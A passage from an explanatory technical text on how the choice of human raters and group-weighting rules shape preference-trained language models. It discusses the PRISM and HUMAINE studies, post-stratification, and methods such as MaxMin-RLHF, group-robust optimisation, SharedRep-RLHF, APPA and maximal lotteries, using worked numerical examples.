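PRISM can still show whether the choice of raters changes the result. Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models using 6,669 conversations from 1,246 participants, with equal numbers of the three conversation types from each person. They treated two answers to the same message as a contest and counted a tie if the ratings were within five points.

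The ranking treats the contests as a random walk between models, in which a move to a model is more likely the more often that model beat the current one. A model's score is the share of time the walk spends on it in the long run. Other rules, such as the mean rating or the average win rate, gave similar results at the top and bottom of the list but different orders in the middle.

The ranking changed depending on who took part and what they discussed. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places when the ranking included only US participants. A small model from Meta's Llama family fell seven places among participants in Asia, and the small model Mistral 7B rose seven among those in Africa. Zephyr 7B, another small model, did well in conversations about controversial subjects and poorly in unguided ones, while Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

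Chance could account for some of the regional shifts. In a random sample of 100 participants, each pair of models was compared only about 14 times, against 168 times in the full set, and the top ten models became hard to distinguish. PRISM has 118 participants from Africa and 60 from Asia. Rankings based on so few people would vary even if every region had the same preferences.

The groups also talked about different things. Older participants asked more about elections and travel than younger ones, and Black participants asked less about climate change than white participants. In regressions of topic on personal attributes and conversation type, 11% of the coefficients were significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%. A group's share of the raters therefore affects which prompts enter the training data, as well as which answers win. Participants still differed in the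 answers they preferred when they asked matching questions, such as whether God exists, which seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked.

### Who picks the model and who lives with it

Kirk and colleagues also tested how the choice of raters affects everyone else. Ideally, they would have trained a separate model on each group's ratings. Because that was beyond the scope of their study, they let small panels of participants choose among the 21 existing models. For each country the experiment had four steps:

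1. Draw a panel at random. Four kinds of panel came from the whole national sample, with 10, 20, 50 or 100 people. Three others had 100 people each, drawn only from men, only from white people or only from people aged 45 and over.
2. Let the panel choose. The winner was the model with the highest mean rating from panel members.
3. Impose that model on four populations: the whole national sample, people who were not men, people who were not white, and people under 45.
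4. Measure the welfare of each population, then repeat with new panels to see how the results vary.

The researchers measured welfare in two ways. The first was the average rating that members of the population had given the imposed model. The second was the average chance that a person had rated it highest when it was among the models answering their opening message. When the researchers used the second measure, panels also chose the model by it. Differences in how people use the rating scale don't affect this measure, but it doesn't capture how much they liked the model.

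Larger panels drawn from the whole sample generally did better than smaller ones and were at least as likely to reach any given level of welfare. Panels drawn from a single group tended to pick models that served people outside that group worse. In the US, the models picked by panels of 100 men served the whole sample worse than those picked by panels of 100 people drawn from the whole sample.

All-white panels were an exception in the US, where 100 white raters appeared to serve the population as a whole better than 100 representative raters did, but served non-white people worse. A developer who looked only at the average would conclude that leaving out non-white raters had improved the model.

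Kirk and colleagues do not explain this finding, but an example shows how it could arise. Suppose a majority group makes up 75% of the population and prefers model X to model Y by 60 to 40, while the minority prefers Y by 70 to 30. Across the population, X wins by 52.5 to 47.5. Because this margin is thin, a random panel of 100 people from the whole population will pick X only about 69% of the time, while a panel of 100 people from the majority will pick it about 98% of the time. The majority panel picks the population's favourite more reliably, so the minority more often gets the model it likes less.

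A second possible cause is that the US sample overrepresented white people, which would tilt the measured average towards their preferences. The evidence for the exception also comes from only a few hundred people in one country.

No model came close to satisfying everyone. In the US, the most successful model had a 45% chance of being a participant's top choice when it was one of the four shown. That is well above the 25% expected from random choice, but most people would still have picked one of the other three. Its chance could only be lower if participants compared it with all 20 other models at once.

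The UK results were similar overall, as were results that included estimated ratings for models a participant had never seen. The experiment cannot separate differences in taste from differences in topic, since a group might favour a model because it handles their usual questions well. It also tests only the choice among finished models, which is a coarser decision than training one, where each group's ratings can shift the result slightly.

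### Post-stratification

A developer who already has unrepresentative ratings can weight each group's ratings by the group's share of the population divided by its share of the raters. In the invented example, non-religious raters get a weight of 0.45/0.75 = 0.6 and religious raters get 0.55/0.25 = 2.2. The training software multiplies the loss from each comparison by the rater's weight, so each religious rater influences the fit almost four times as much as each non-religious one.

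Weighting changes the split on every pair from 75–25 to 45–55, and the order of the three responses reverses.

| | Expected wins before weighting | Expected wins after weighting | Fitted score after weighting | Mean value to population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 1.5 | 0.9 | −0.13 | 4.5 |
| Mixed | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 8 |
| Faith-based | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.13 | 5.5 |

The faith-based response now comes first, and the top response's mean value to the population rises from 4.5 to 5.5. The mixed response still does not win, although its mean value is 8.

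No other pair of group weights would make the mixed response win outright. Non-religious raters prefer it to the faith-based response, and religious raters prefer it to the secular one, so its expected wins always total 1.0. One of the other two responses has more than 1.0 unless the groups have equal weight, in which case all three tie. Post-stratification corrects how much each group counts, but it does not change the Borda rule.

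The narrow 55–45 split also makes the trained model less one-sided than a wider split would. If the original model wrote the three responses equally often, training with a drift penalty of $\beta = 1$ makes it write the faith-based response 38% of the time, the mixed one 33% and the secular one 29%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the figures become 75%, 20% and 5%.

Weighting has a statistical cost, because the result depends heavily on a few people. Survey researchers express this cost as an effective sample size, using an approximation introduced by the statistician Leslie Kish:

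$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of rater $i$. With 1,000 raters in the example, 750 have a weight of 0.6 and 250 have a weight of 2.2, so

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1000^2}{750 \times 0.36 + 250 \times 4.84} \approx 676$$

The weighted result is about as precise as an unweighted one from 676 people. For a near-even split, the 95% margin of error grows from 3.1 percentage points to 3.8. If only 5% of the raters had been religious, each of them would need a weight of 11, and the effective sample size would fall to about 160. The approximation assumes that opinions vary about as much within each group. In the invented example, members of each group all agree, so the weighted split would be exact, but members of real groups often disagree.

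Weighting also assumes that the religious people in the sample resemble the religious people outside it, and a larger sample doesn't guarantee that. Suppose that 95% of religious people in the population would pick the faith-based response over the secular one, but that religious people who do paid online tasks are less devout and only 60% of them would. In the population, the faith-based response would win by 52 to 48, since 95% of the 55% who are religious is about 52%. The weighted ratings would put its support at only 33%, even with the correct share of religious people.

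Weighting groups by their census shares is only one option. A developer could instead weight every group equally or give more weight to whichever group the model serves worst.

### How little a small group's ratings reveal

A sample can give a fair picture of the whole population and say very little about a minority within it. Take a group that makes up 6% of a country. In a perfectly matched sample of 300, it has 18 members. If people in a random sample of size $n$ split about evenly, the 95% margin of error is

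$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}}$$

The margin of error is about 6 percentage points for the full sample of 300 and about 23 for the group of 18. If 12 of the 18 prefer one response, the group's true support for it could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 88%, so the developer could not be sure that most of the group prefers it.

Subgroups defined by a combination of attributes have even fewer participants. In Prolific's example, a subgroup that makes up 0.2% of the population works out to 0.6 of a person in a sample of 300. Prolific's software always assigns at least one participant, so the company warns that one person may represent an entire subgroup. The survey then includes the subgroup, but one person's preferences cannot show what the subgroup prefers or how much its members disagree. Wu and Bodhwani also distinguish between having data that could be split by group and having enough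 data for the split to be informative.

Recruiting more people in the same proportions is expensive. To get a margin of error of 6 points for the 6% group, the developer would need 300 of its members, and therefore 5,000 people in total. Prolific says it can deliver a representative UK sample of at most about 2,000 people, which would include 120 members of the group and leave a margin of 9 points.

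A cheaper approach is to recruit extra people from the small group and then give their responses less weight. With 300 people from the group and 300 from everyone else, the weights are 0.12 and 1.88. The developer gets the 6-point margin for the group with 600 people in total, and the effective sample size for the whole population is about 338, slightly more than the original 300.

### HUMAINE

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) follow this approach in a much larger study of British and American raters, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. In their survey, HUMAINE, 23,404 people compared 28 models. The researchers set targets for 22 groups, defined by age, ethnicity and political affiliation within each country, and collected between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons from each group.

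Participants chose their own subject and sent each message to two unnamed models at once. After at least three exchanges, they chose the better model, or declared a tie, on four specific qualities and overall. Someone who belonged to several of the groups could take part once for each.

Petrova and colleagues fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties. It gives every language model a general score $\theta$, plus an adjustment for each age, ethnic and political group. The method pulls the adjustments towards zero, most strongly where data is thin, so a handful of unusual ratings cannot produce a large difference between groups. They then calculated a score for the whole population:

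$$\theta^{\text{pop}} = \theta + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\left(\bar{u}^{\text{age}} + \bar{u}^{\text{ethnicity}} + \bar{u}^{\text{politics}}\right)$$

Each $\bar{u}$ is the average adjustment for that attribute, weighted by the groups' population shares. This weighting post-stratifies the fitted scores rather than the individual ratings. The factor $1/\sqrt{3}$ keeps three sets of adjustments on the same scale as a single set.

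Large differences between age groups can nearly cancel out in a population score. Suppose a language model's score has an adjustment of +0.3 among young people, 0 among the middle-aged and −0.3 among older people, with population shares of 28%, 32% and 40%. The average adjustment for age is −0.036, so age lowers the population score by only 0.02.

Age divided the raters most. On average, a language model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was first overall and first among older people in both countries. Older raters also declared more ties (12.5%) than the youngest group (9.7%).

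These shifts are better evidence than PRISM's regional ones, because each group has far more data. But many of the lower-placed models had scores too close to separate, so a small difference in score could shift a model's rank by several places. Participants also chose their own topics, so the age differences might partly reflect what people of different ages talk about. HUMAINE did not stratify by religion, education or gender, so its finding that age matters most applies only among the three attributes it tested.

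Petrova and colleagues describe all their population weights as census data, including those for political affiliation. They name no other source, but neither country's census records which party people support.

Their method also assumes that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics add up. To check this, they examined how often people with different combinations of these traits declared ties. The assumption worked well for age and politics in the US, where interactions between the two accounted for 7% of the variation between groups. For politics and ethnicity in the UK, the figure was 50%. Some of that may be noise, since the group of Black supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing party, had 26 observations. Even with 23,404 participants, nearly half of the three-way combinations had fewer than 100 observations, so they did not estimate a separate effect for each.

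All three authors work for Prolific, which sells access to demographically balanced samples and so benefits from evidence that unbalanced ones mislead. They have released their data for others to check. Half of PRISM's authors worked in academia and half in industry, but they also used Prolific participants, so agreement between the two studies would not rule out a bias in who joins Prolific.

### When the total is right and the groups are wrong

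Even if a developer solves all these problems and has accurate shares for every group, a trained model could match the population's overall preferences perfectly and still be wrong about every group. Wu and Bodhwani show this using an invented question with two possible answers, A and B, and two groups of equal size. In one group, 80% of people choose A, and in the other, 20% do. A model that swaps the two groups would correctly predict that 50% of the population chooses A, but its prediction for each group would be off by 60 points.

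The groups' errors can also cancel when a model does not reverse the groups. In the running example, all non-religious people and no religious people would pick the secular response over the faith-based one, so 45% of the population would pick it. A model that gives every person a 45% chance of picking it also gets the total exactly right, but it is 55 points too low for non-religious people and 45 points too high for religious people. A reward model that does not take raters' attributes as an input can only make predictions of this kind, because it gives one figure for everyone.

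## One model with deliberately chosen group weights

A reward model that gives each response one score for all groups cannot show which groups the response serves badly. A developer who knows each rater's group can instead fit a separate reward model to each group's ratings and still train a single language model for everyone. The developer then has to decide how much weight to give each group's score.

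Write $r_g(x,y)$ for group $g$'s score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $V_g(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[r_g(x,y)]$ for the average score that group $g$ gives to the responses of model $\pi$. If there are $K$ groups and group $g$ makes up a share $q_g$ of the population, the usual rules are:

- Population-proportional weights: $\max_\pi \sum_g q_g V_g(\pi)$
- Equal weights: $\max_\pi \frac{1}{K}\sum_g V_g(\pi)$
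- Worst-off weighting, or the max-min rule: $\max_\pi \min_g V_g(\pi)$

Training under any of these rules also includes the penalty for drifting from the original model. The table applies the rules to the values in the invented example.

| | Non-religious (45%) | Religious (55%) | Population weights | Equal weights | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 10 | 0 | 4.5 | 5 | 0 |
| Mixed | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
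| Faith-based | 0 | 10 | 5.5 | 5 | 0 |

All three rules pick the mixed response. Post-stratification used the same population shares but picked the faith-based one, because people's choices don't show that everyone values the mixed response at 8.

Separate reward models don't recover that information if they also learn from comparisons. Everyone within a group agrees, so with a small penalty on large scores, the non-religious model scores the secular, mixed and faith-based responses $+a$, $0$ and $-a$, and the religious model reverses these scores. Population weights favour the faith-based response by $0.1a$, and equal weights produce a three-way tie. Max-min still picks the mixed response, which scores 0 with both groups, but an even coin toss between the other two responses also averages 0 with both. Their true values differ, at 8 for the mixed response and 5 for the coin toss.

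The coin toss matters because a language model can give different answers to the same message on different occasions. If the mixed response did not exist, the secular and faith-based responses would tie under max-min as fixed answers, since each gives one group 0. A model that writes each of them half the time gives both groups an average of 5, which is the best possible minimum. No user receives a response worth 5, though, because half the religious users get a secular reply and half the non-religious users get a prayer, which are worth 0 to them. Population weights would instead produce the faith-based response every time, which gives a mean of 5.5 overall but 0 for non-religious users.

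Max-min also depends on the arbitrary zero point of each group's scores, which cannot affect a weighted sum's choice. If every score in the religious group's reward model were 10 points higher, the secular response would score 10 with both groups and beat the mixed response, whose lowest score would still be 8. A developer can remove the arbitrary zero by measuring each group's gain over the original model. The units remain a problem for all three rules, because a group whose members choose more consistently gets larger gaps between its scores.

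### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) introduced the max-min rule to language model training in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They took it from the egalitarian principle in social choice theory, under which society should maximise the utility of its worst-off members.

They begin with what they call an impossibility result. Their theorem gives a lower bound on how much group $g$, which supplies a share $s_g$ of the comparisons, loses when it gets the pooled model instead of the best model for its own preferences:

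$$\text{loss to group } g \;\ge\; C \cdot \frac{\epsilon\,(1 - s_g)}{\beta^2}$$

Here $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group's preferences are, $\beta$ is the drift penalty, and $C$ combines constants that depend on the reward model and the training. With two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between their preferences. The loss is largest for a small group with unusual preferences.

The running example illustrates the factor $1 - s_g$. Religious raters supply 25% of the comparisons, and the pooled rate at which the faith-based response beats the secular one differs from their own rate by 75 points, but from the non-religious raters' rate by only 25.

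When groups want different things, no single model can match every group's ideal. The theorem shows this for a pooled model, but it is also true of one trained with max-min, so "impossibility" is a strong word for the result. In the running example, the mixed response also leaves each group two points short of its favourite. The argument for max-min therefore has to depend on how it distributes the shortfall among the groups.

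Chakraborty and colleagues did not assume that the developer knows who belongs to which group. Their method alternates between two steps:

1. Assign each rater to whichever reward model best predicts that rater's picks.
2. Refit each reward model to the raters assigned to it.

The developer sets the number of groups in advance. This stage is unnecessary when the data records people's attributes. In each round of training, the software finds the group with the lowest average score under the current model and updates the model to raise that score.

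The experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because they used small models and no human raters. The first trained GPT-2, a model from 2019, to continue film reviews. In the simulated population, 80% preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Training with a single reward model made the reviews positive but left them long, while max-min training made them positive and short. A review can easily satisfy both preferences, so this test resembles the running example with the mixed response available.

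The second experiment used Tulu 2, a seven-billion-parameter model, and used GPT-4 to simulate raters with opposing tastes. As the majority grew from half of the raters to ten-elevenths, a single reward model's accuracy on the minority's choices fell from 70% to 42%, which is worse than guessing. Its accuracy on the majority's choices rose from 67% to 72%.

GPT-4 also judged the trained models against the original Tulu 2. For one pair of groups, the model trained on a ten-to-one mix won 55% of comparisons by the majority's standard and 45% by the minority's. The max-min model won 57.5% and 60%. However, the max-min model appears to have been trained on an even split of raters, so it is fairer to compare it with a single reward model also trained on an even split, which won 56% and 52%. For the other two pairs of groups, max-min beat the even-split model by 0.8 to 2.9 points. With only 50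 test prompts, the margin of error on a win rate is roughly 14 points, so most of max-min's apparent benefit could come from balancing the data.

### Shifting weight towards groups with high loss

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applied the same idea to direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model. Group-robust preference optimisation minimises the highest loss of any group:

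$$\min_\pi \max_g L_g(\pi)$$

$L_g(\pi)$ is the average direct preference optimisation loss on group $g$'s comparisons. This loss depends only on differences between scores, so the arbitrary zero point that is a problem for max-min on rewards does not affect it.

The algorithm keeps a weight $w_g$ for each group, and the weights sum to one. At each step it does the following:

1. Draw one comparison from the data, so that a group with a tenth of the data comes up a tenth of the time.
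2. Compute the loss $\ell$ on that comparison and multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\gamma \ell N / N_g)$, where $\gamma$ is a step size, $N$ is the total number of comparisons and $N_g$ is the number from that group.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they sum to one again.
4. Update the language model to reduce the loss on that comparison, with the size of the update multiplied by $w_g N / N_g$.

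The factor $N/N_g$ compensates for how rarely a small group's comparisons appear. If the weights never changed, the procedure would weight the groups equally. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have average losses of 0.9 and 0.4. With a step size of 0.5 and constant losses, the weights would reach about 92% and 8% after ten steps. In practice, training reduces the first group's loss, and the weights settle once neither group is clearly worse off.

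That works well when a group's loss is high because the model has not yet learned its preferences, but badly when the group's own members disagree. If they split 60–40 on every pair, no model can get their average loss below 0.67, whereas a group that splits 95–5 can reach 0.20. The algorithm would keep giving weight to the divided group even after the model had learned all it could about that group's preferences.

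Ramesh and colleagues also add the group's name or description to the prompt. The model can then give a faith-based response to religious users and a secular response to everyone else, so it doesn't have to favor one group's preferences over another's. In this setting, the weights mainly correct for some groups' preferences being harder to learn than others. The conflict between groups returns if the prompt doesn't identify the user's group.

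In simulations with 300 comparisons, group-robust optimisation had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary training. It also beat equal weighting, but by less when the groups differed only in size. Ramesh and colleagues then trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,554 survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. They used data from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, and treated each country's most popular answer as the preferred response and a random other answer as the rejected one. This discards the preferences of everyone in the country who didn't choose the most popular answer. Group-robust optimisation put more weight on two countries whose answers the model already predicted poorly, and it lowered the highest loss and raised the lowest accuracy across countries.

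Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers little when groups are balanced and equally hard to learn. They also warn that the max-min objective may be too conservative and reduce average performance.

### When the worst-off group is also the smallest

Max-min relies most heavily on one group's reward model, and that group may have supplied very few ratings. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, identify this as the main weakness of MaxMin-RLHF. Their bound on the error in a group's estimated reward shrinks with the square root of the group's number of comparisons. A group that supplied 100 of 10,000 comparisons therefore has an error bound ten times as large as it would be with all 10,000. When they repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities, the max-min model served the minority worse as its share of the data fell, and served it almost as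 well as the majority only when that share was about 20%.

Taking the minimum of noisy estimates biases the result downward. Suppose a model serves 20 groups equally well, and the developer estimates each group's average score with the same random error. The lowest of the 20 estimates will on average be almost 1.9 standard errors below the true score. Training would then favor a group that came last only because of sampling error. Mukherjee and colleagues also calculate how many comparisons are enough to identify the worst-off group reliably. Part of that number depends on the gap between the worst-off group and the next, and halving the gap, as they measure it, multiplies that part by about 16.

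Their solution is to let groups share what they have in common. Each group's reward model has a list of parameters $\theta_g$, which they write as

$$\theta_g = B\,v_g$$

The matrix $B$, learned from everyone's ratings, describes a small number of traits, such as brevity or correctness. The vector $v_g$ describes how much group $g$ cares about each trait. If there are two traits and a reward model has 1,000 parameters, the group's own ratings are needed to estimate only two weights, instead of the 1,000 parameters of a separate model.

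Mukherjee and colleagues prove an error bound for this method that shrinks as the whole dataset grows. The proof assumes that every group's preferences are mixtures of the same few traits. If religious people care about something that nobody else's ratings reflect, the model can learn it only from religious people's ratings, which are again too few.

They compared separate and shared reward models, both with the max-min rule, on two tasks with simulated groups. In the film-review task, the majority wanted short reviews and the minority wanted reviews that were mainly positive but also short. In the school mathematics task, both groups gave some weight to correct answers, but the majority wanted brevity and the minority wanted detailed, question-led explanations. The table shows the minority's average score.

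| Minority's share of data | Reviews, separate | Reviews, shared | Mathematics, separate | Mathematics, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True preferences known | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

Sharing helped most when the minority was tiny. In the mathematics task, separate models did better once the minority supplied 15% of the data, perhaps because the shared traits no longer made up for restricting what each group could want. The separate models' scores in that task are also erratic, and are lower at 5% than at 1%, so the exact crossover point may not mean much. The researchers built a common trait into both tasks, which favours their method, and the experiments don't test how much real religious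 or national groups have in common.

### What the max-min rule can cost

If a rule gives the wrong answer even when every score is correct, better estimates cannot fix it. Suppose response X has a value of 9 for 99% of people and 3 for the other 1%, while response Y has a value of 4 for everyone.

| | 99% group | 1% group | Population weights | Equal weights | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
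| X | 9 | 3 | 8.94 | 6 | 3 |
| Y | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Max-min picks Y, and the mean falls from 8.94 to 4. Out of 10,000 people, 100 gain one point each and 9,900 lose five each. A lottery between X and Y would not help, because any chance of X lowers the minimum. The choice would be the same if the minority were one person in a million, because the max-min formula does not include group size.

If the values in the table are right, Y is very hard to defend. A defender of max-min could reply that a 3 might mean the model insults someone's religion, while the difference between 4 and 9 is only one of style. Many people would then accept Y, but the values in the table would be wrong, because they make the insult only one point worse than a dull answer. The example also shows that a high minimum is not enough to recommend a model, because a developer needs to know how much worse off everyone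 else is as a result.

The result also depends on how people are divided into groups. If the 1% are spread evenly across all the recorded groups, each group's average for X is 8.94 and max-min picks X. These people decide the outcome if the developer's data identifies them as a group, and have almost no influence otherwise. Max-min is the same as maximising the average when there is only one group, but when every person is a separate group it favours the least satisfied individual, who may want something harmful. The attributes used to define groups determine where the rule falls between these extremes.

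Adding groups can lower the minimum that max-min achieves but never raise it, and splitting a group into parts with identical preferences has no effect. Equal weighting, however, is sensitive to such splits. In the running example, suppose the developer replaces "religious" with five religions whose members all have the same preferences as before. Equal weights now give religious people five-sixths of the total, so the faith-based response scores 8.3 and beats the mixed response, which scores 8, only because the list of religions is longer. This kind of split doesn't affect population weighting, since the parts' shares add up to the original share.

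Grouping people by their ratings still leaves the choice to the developer, who sets the number of groups in MaxMin-RLHF, and it makes that choice harder for outsiders to recognise and object to.

### Between the average and the minimum

Ramesh and colleagues suggest a parameter that trades worst-group performance against average performance, though they leave open how to set it. A formula that Park and colleagues introduced in 2024 covers the whole range:

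$$A_\alpha(r_1,\dots,r_K) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{g} e^{\alpha r_g}\right)$$

This approaches the plain average of the groups' scores as $\alpha$ approaches zero, and the lowest group's score as $\alpha$ becomes very negative. In the example of X and Y, with the two groups counted equally, X scores 5.6 at $\alpha = -0.1$, which is above Y's 4, but only 3.7 at $\alpha = -1$. The two tie at about $\alpha = -0.68$. If the formula weighted each group by its population share, they would tie at about $\alpha = -4.6$. A developer cannot work out the right value of $\alpha$ from the formula.

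Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, adjust the weights during training instead of fixing one parameter in advance. Their method is for groups that keep their data on their own computers. A central server sends each group the language model's responses, and each group sends back scores. For every group, the server keeps a running average $h_g$, made up of 80% of the previous value and 20% of the latest average score. The next weight is

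$$w_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_{k} e^{(1-h_k)/0.1}}$$

If one group has a running average of 0.8 and another has 0.7, the first gets a weight of 27% and the second 73%. The better-served group still affects the result, whereas max-min uses only the lowest score at each step. The server combines the scores with a variant of the formula above, in which each group's weight multiplies its score inside the exponential. It returns to a plain average when the groups' scores are nearly equal.

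The preferences in the experiments come from surveys. A small model predicts how each group would answer a multiple-choice question, and the language model scores higher the closer its distribution of answers is to the group's. The prompt does not name a group, so the language model must use the same distribution for every group. The next table gives the results for GlobalOpinionQA on a scale from 0 to 1, with the average across countries first and the worst-served country second.

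| Language model | Plain average | Minimum | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.824 / 0.809 |

For the two larger models, training on the minimum did not even produce a higher minimum than training on the average. A plausible reason is that training on the minimum uses only the lowest score at each step, which gives the model less to learn from.

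Srewa and colleagues report that APPA improves the worst-served group's result by up to 28% over plain averaging. The figure matches a different task, in which Gemma ranked the answers and the lowest country score was 0.461 with APPA and 0.359 with averaging. Both methods started from a version of Gemma already trained on the single most common answer to each question, which had reduced its lowest country score from 0.434 to 0.329. Averaging recovered only part of this loss, while APPA ended slightly above the original model.

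Training on the minimum sometimes gave better results than APPA. On a survey of American demographic groups, it gave Qwen a higher average, 0.823 against 0.780, which Srewa and colleagues attribute to the model's small size. When the models ranked answers to the same survey, training on the minimum also gave slightly better worst-group results for Llama and Qwen. All of these tests use multiple-choice answers and predicted preferences, rather than people's ratings of written replies, such as a reply about bereavement.

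### A lottery between finished models

A developer or a company buying access to AI can also apply group weights when choosing among existing models. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose choosing a set of models and assigning a probability to each. Their method evaluates models but doesn't train them.

A maximal lottery is a random choice between models that wins at least half the time, on average, against any single rival. It uses pooled votes, so one group can still fare badly. The robust version looks for the lottery $p$ with the best guaranteed win rate over every group $g$ and every rival model $j$:

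$$\max_p \min_{g}\min_{j} \Pr_g(p \succ j)$$

The guarantee cannot exceed 50%, because no lottery can beat itself more than half the time. Another setting limits how far the groups' weights can move from their observed shares. At 0 the method uses the pooled votes, and at 1 it protects every group.

Khalaf and colleagues tested this on votes from LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models, and grouped the votes by the language of the prompt. For the five most disputed pairs of models, two randomly chosen language groups disagreed about which model was better 42% to 47% of the time. The ordinary maximal lottery always chose Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery divided its choices among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. This raised the win rate in the worst-served group.

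The improvement held on votes the researchers set aside, though the best-served groups did modestly worse. The gap between win rates on the original votes and the held-out votes fell from about 6% to about 2%. Results also improved for the worst-served groups when HUMAINE votes were grouped by ethnicity. However, LMArena identifies voters only by language, and a model may lose among Polish speakers because it writes poor Polish. That would be a difference in quality, and mixing in other models is only one way to fix it.

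The robust lottery fails in the running example when it is applied to responses instead of models. Non-religious people always prefer the secular response to the mixed one, and religious people always prefer the faith-based response to it, so the mixed response has a guaranteed win rate of zero. The best robust lottery is an even toss between the secular and faith-based responses, which has a guaranteed win rate of 25%. It gives each group an average value of 5, while the mixed response would have given each group 8. Protecting the worst-off group does not produce a compromise if success is measured by how often a response comes first.

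### Weights that predict well

Equal weights have some apparent empirical support. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to predict how a country's people would answer survey questions. The method involves no training on preferences. A language model picks the attributes relevant to a question, and software combines them into groups and estimates each group's size from public statistics. The language model then writes several perspectives for each group and predicts how a person with each perspective would answer. The method averages these predictions within each group, then averages the groups to predict the country's answers.

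The researchers compared three ways of weighting the groups when averaging them: by population share, equally, and inversely, which favours smaller groups. They tested each against real answers from 131 countries, covering 28,763 combinations of country and question. They measured error with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when the predicted and actual answers match exactly.

| Language model | Population weights | Equal weights | Inverse weights |
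|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.2884 | 0.2869 | 0.2870 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.2749 | 0.2669 | 0.2670 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.2750 | 0.2681 | 0.2682 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.2835 | 0.2757 | 0.2758 |

Equal weights reduced the error by 0.5% to 3%. Inverse weights reduced it by nearly the same amount, as one would expect, because each group's inverse weight is based on one minus its share, and with many groups those values are all close together.

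The result looks paradoxical because a country's answers are by definition the average of its groups' answers weighted by population. Equal weights can predict better only if something else in the calculation is wrong. Wu and colleagues found that their predictions were less accurate for groups with larger weights. Suppose one group makes up 80% of the population and 60% of its members support a policy, while 40% of the remaining population support it. National support is then 56%. If the method predicts 80% support in the large group and 40% in the small one, population weights give 72% and equal weights give 60%. Equal weights are incorrect, but they give a closer estimate here because they reduce the influence of the worse prediction.

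The population weights were also only approximate. The researchers knew the share of each age group and each religion, for example, but not of each combination, so they multiplied the shares together as if age and religion were unrelated. This inaccuracy is another reason why giving the weights less importance could help.

None of this shows how much influence each group should have over a model that everyone uses. The experiment uses weights to bring a forecast closer to the correct answer, which is the survey result. When religious and non-religious people want different replies to a message about a loss, no survey result can settle which reply the model should give. If a better language model predicted large groups as accurately as small ones, population weights would probably give the better forecast, but that wouldn't weaken any group's claim to equal treatment.

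## Training on one group's preferences at a time

A developer can avoid choosing weights for a shared model by giving different groups different answers. In the invented example, a model trained only on religious people's ratings gives the faith-based response, and one trained only on non-religious people's ratings gives the secular response. Each group then gets a reply worth 10 to its members, compared with 8 for the mixed response, which is the best shared reply. This two-point gain requires identifying which group each user belongs to.

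### Forms of separation

The most direct approach is to split the preference data by group and run the usual training on each part, which produces a separate language model for each group. Because full copies of a large model are expensive to store and run, developers can instead train an adapter for each group. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes the behaviour of a shared model.

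Training a separate reward model for each group gives the developer more options. The developer can use each reward model to train a separate language model, or combine their scores to train a shared one, as MaxMin-RLHF does. The developer can also leave the language model unchanged, have it write several drafts, and send the one that the reward model for the user's group scores highest. This last method can only choose among the drafts the language model writes. If the model writes a faith-based reply 2% of the time, there is only a 28% chance that a set of 16 drafts contains at least one.

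The developer can also train one language model that takes a group label as part of its prompt, as Ramesh and colleagues did in group-robust preference optimisation. Write $\pi(y \mid x, g)$ for the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ under label $g$. Without the drift penalty, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_g q_g\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, g)}\big[r_g(x,y)\big]$$

Each term depends only on what the model writes under one label. A flexible enough model can therefore maximise every term at once, and the group weights $q_g$ no longer affect the result. Real models share parameters across labels, so training on one group's ratings also changes the answers that other groups get. This can help a group with few ratings, much as shared traits do in SharedRep-RLHF, but it can also make the answers differ less than the groups' preferences do.

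A label can also work without preference training. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) calls this persona prompting and contrasts it with fine-tuning, which requires computing power and access to the model's weights. A company that rents someone else's model may have no option but prompting. The model then relies only on what it already associates with the group.

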